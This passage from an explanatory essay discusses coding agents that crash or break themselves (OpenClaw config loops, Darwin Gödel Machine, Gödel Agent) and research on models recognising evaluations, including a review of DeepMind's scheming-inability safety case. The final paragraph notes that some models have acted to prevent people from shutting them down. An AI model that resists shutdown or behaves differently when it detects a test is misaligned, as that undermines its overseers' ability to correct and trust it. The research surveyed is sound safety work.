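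An agent may also be unable to remember the accident. SynapseAI's *Bug* (2026), a repost of a report that a coding agent filed for an OpenClaw user, describes a loop in which this happens. The user asks an agent to set up a new model provider. The agent changes the configuration, which restarts the gateway and shuts the agent down. Because the request is still in the queue, the agent starts again, makes the same change and is shut down again. It apparently stops before it can record that it has finished, so Bensinger's point about forgotten tampering applies. A version that knew exactly how the gateway worked could avoid the loop by looking for traces of its earlier attempt, but programmers could also fix the problem by clearing the queue first.

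Other crashes come from links between processes that neither the agent nor its user can easily see. SynapseAI's *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* reports that when Anthropic's coding agent ran in an isolated software environment, ending a background process also ended the agent. This happened whether the agent or the user ended the process, so the fault does not depend on how the model represents itself.

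A command that is too broad would be better evidence of ignorance. For example, if an agent's harness runs as a process called "node" and the agent ends every process with that name, it will end its own harness too. The agent may not have known that its harness was one of them, or it may have known and overlooked it. A log could help distinguish these two cases by showing whether the agent had looked up its own process number first.

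Developers have responded mainly by protecting the configuration from outside the model. SkillsMP's *config-guard* is an add-on for OpenClaw intended to stop agents from "killing themselves" with bad edits. It backs up the configuration, checks each change and restores the old version if something goes wrong. It cites several crashes on 4 February 2026, including one in which an agent had added settings that did not exist. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway now blocks changes that look accidental, such as one that would shrink the file by more than half, unless the change explicitly allows for this. Such checks work whether the agent is ignorant, careless or willing to take the risk.

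### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some researchers design agents to change themselves. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. In practice, most changes can't be proved beneficial, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with tests.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which uses the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model reads the record of that agent's failures and proposes an improvement, which the agent makes to a copy of its own code. The resulting new agent joins the archive if it shows on ten programming tasks that it can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it and keeps the parent.

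The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. But almost half of the new agents had lost the basic ability to edit code. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions of the system for comparison:

| Who edits the code | New agents that could still edit code | Best score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive edits itself | 51.3% | 50% |
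| Only the latest working agent edits itself | 32.5% | 23% |
| The original agent edits all the others | 32.5% | 39% |

These failures look like ordinary programming mistakes. When the original agent edited other agents' code, about two thirds of the results were broken, exactly as many as when the latest agent edited itself, so an agent can evidently break an agent's code without having a blind spot about itself. The comparison is imperfect because the original agent had cruder tools than many of its descendants, and the figures appear to come from one run of each version. The agents also had little reason to treat the code as their own, since the separate model had to write its proposal as a request that any software engineer could carry out.

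The archive works like the resets in reinforcement learning, because it keeps a copy of the agent from before each edit. If each edit had a 51.3 per cent chance of leaving a working agent and nobody kept a copy of the old one, only about 3.6 per cent of agents would survive five edits. With the archive, these agents could recover from mistakes that would have permanently disabled a single machine, just as the learners that drank whisky started the next episode sober.

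*Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an older system that changes its own code as it runs. In 100 trials on a set of mathematics problems, 4 per cent ended unexpectedly, typically after the agent had changed the part of its program that makes improvements. Performance fell temporarily in 92 per cent of the trials, and in 14 per cent the agent finished worse than it started. The 4 per cent figure cannot be compared with the failure rate in Zhang's experiment, because it counts whole trials rather than single edits and because the program had a way to catch errors. But these few cases come closer to the anvil problem, since the agent damaged the part of itself that it would have needed to repair the damage.

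Later systems let the agent change more of itself. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, alters its own tools while it works on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions another system, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues had kept the archive and the choice of parents outside their agents' control, and suggested that designers might include a part that the agent cannot modify and that can stop the rest. The failure rates above come from systems built on much older models. Current models write better code and would probably break themselves less often, but the evidence about them is mostly anecdotes like those from OpenClaw users.

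None of these edits changed the weights. Zhang and colleagues want future versions to rewrite the scripts that train their models. A bad edit could then produce an agent with a worse policy, and the archive would have to keep copies of the weights as well as the code.

### What models know about their own situation

The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests what language models know about themselves, including whether they can recognise that they are being evaluated. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites this work and a related finding that models can describe some of their own habits, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being trained to describe them. These models therefore have some knowledge of their own policy.

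More recently, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of the six models examined to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it. The classifier may also have relied partly on differences in how people write tests.

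Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness are more relevant to the machine a model runs on, because some of them require the model to discover and use hidden constraints on its deployment. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), models did not do this reliably. The reviewers consider this only weak evidence that the models lack situational awareness, because the tests cover a narrow range of tasks and a model could fail them by giving up too soon or using its tools badly.

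Recognising a test is also different from knowing which process, file or server one depends on. A model may know that it is a language model on a company's server but not that its harness is process 4312 on the laptop it is cleaning up. It can find this out by listing the processes, and its design, unlike AIXI's, does not prevent it from treating the answer as a fact about itself. Its training data also contain many descriptions of computers that stopped working after someone damaged them. Some models have acted to prevent people from shutting them down, which counts against the idea that they cannot represent their own shutdown.
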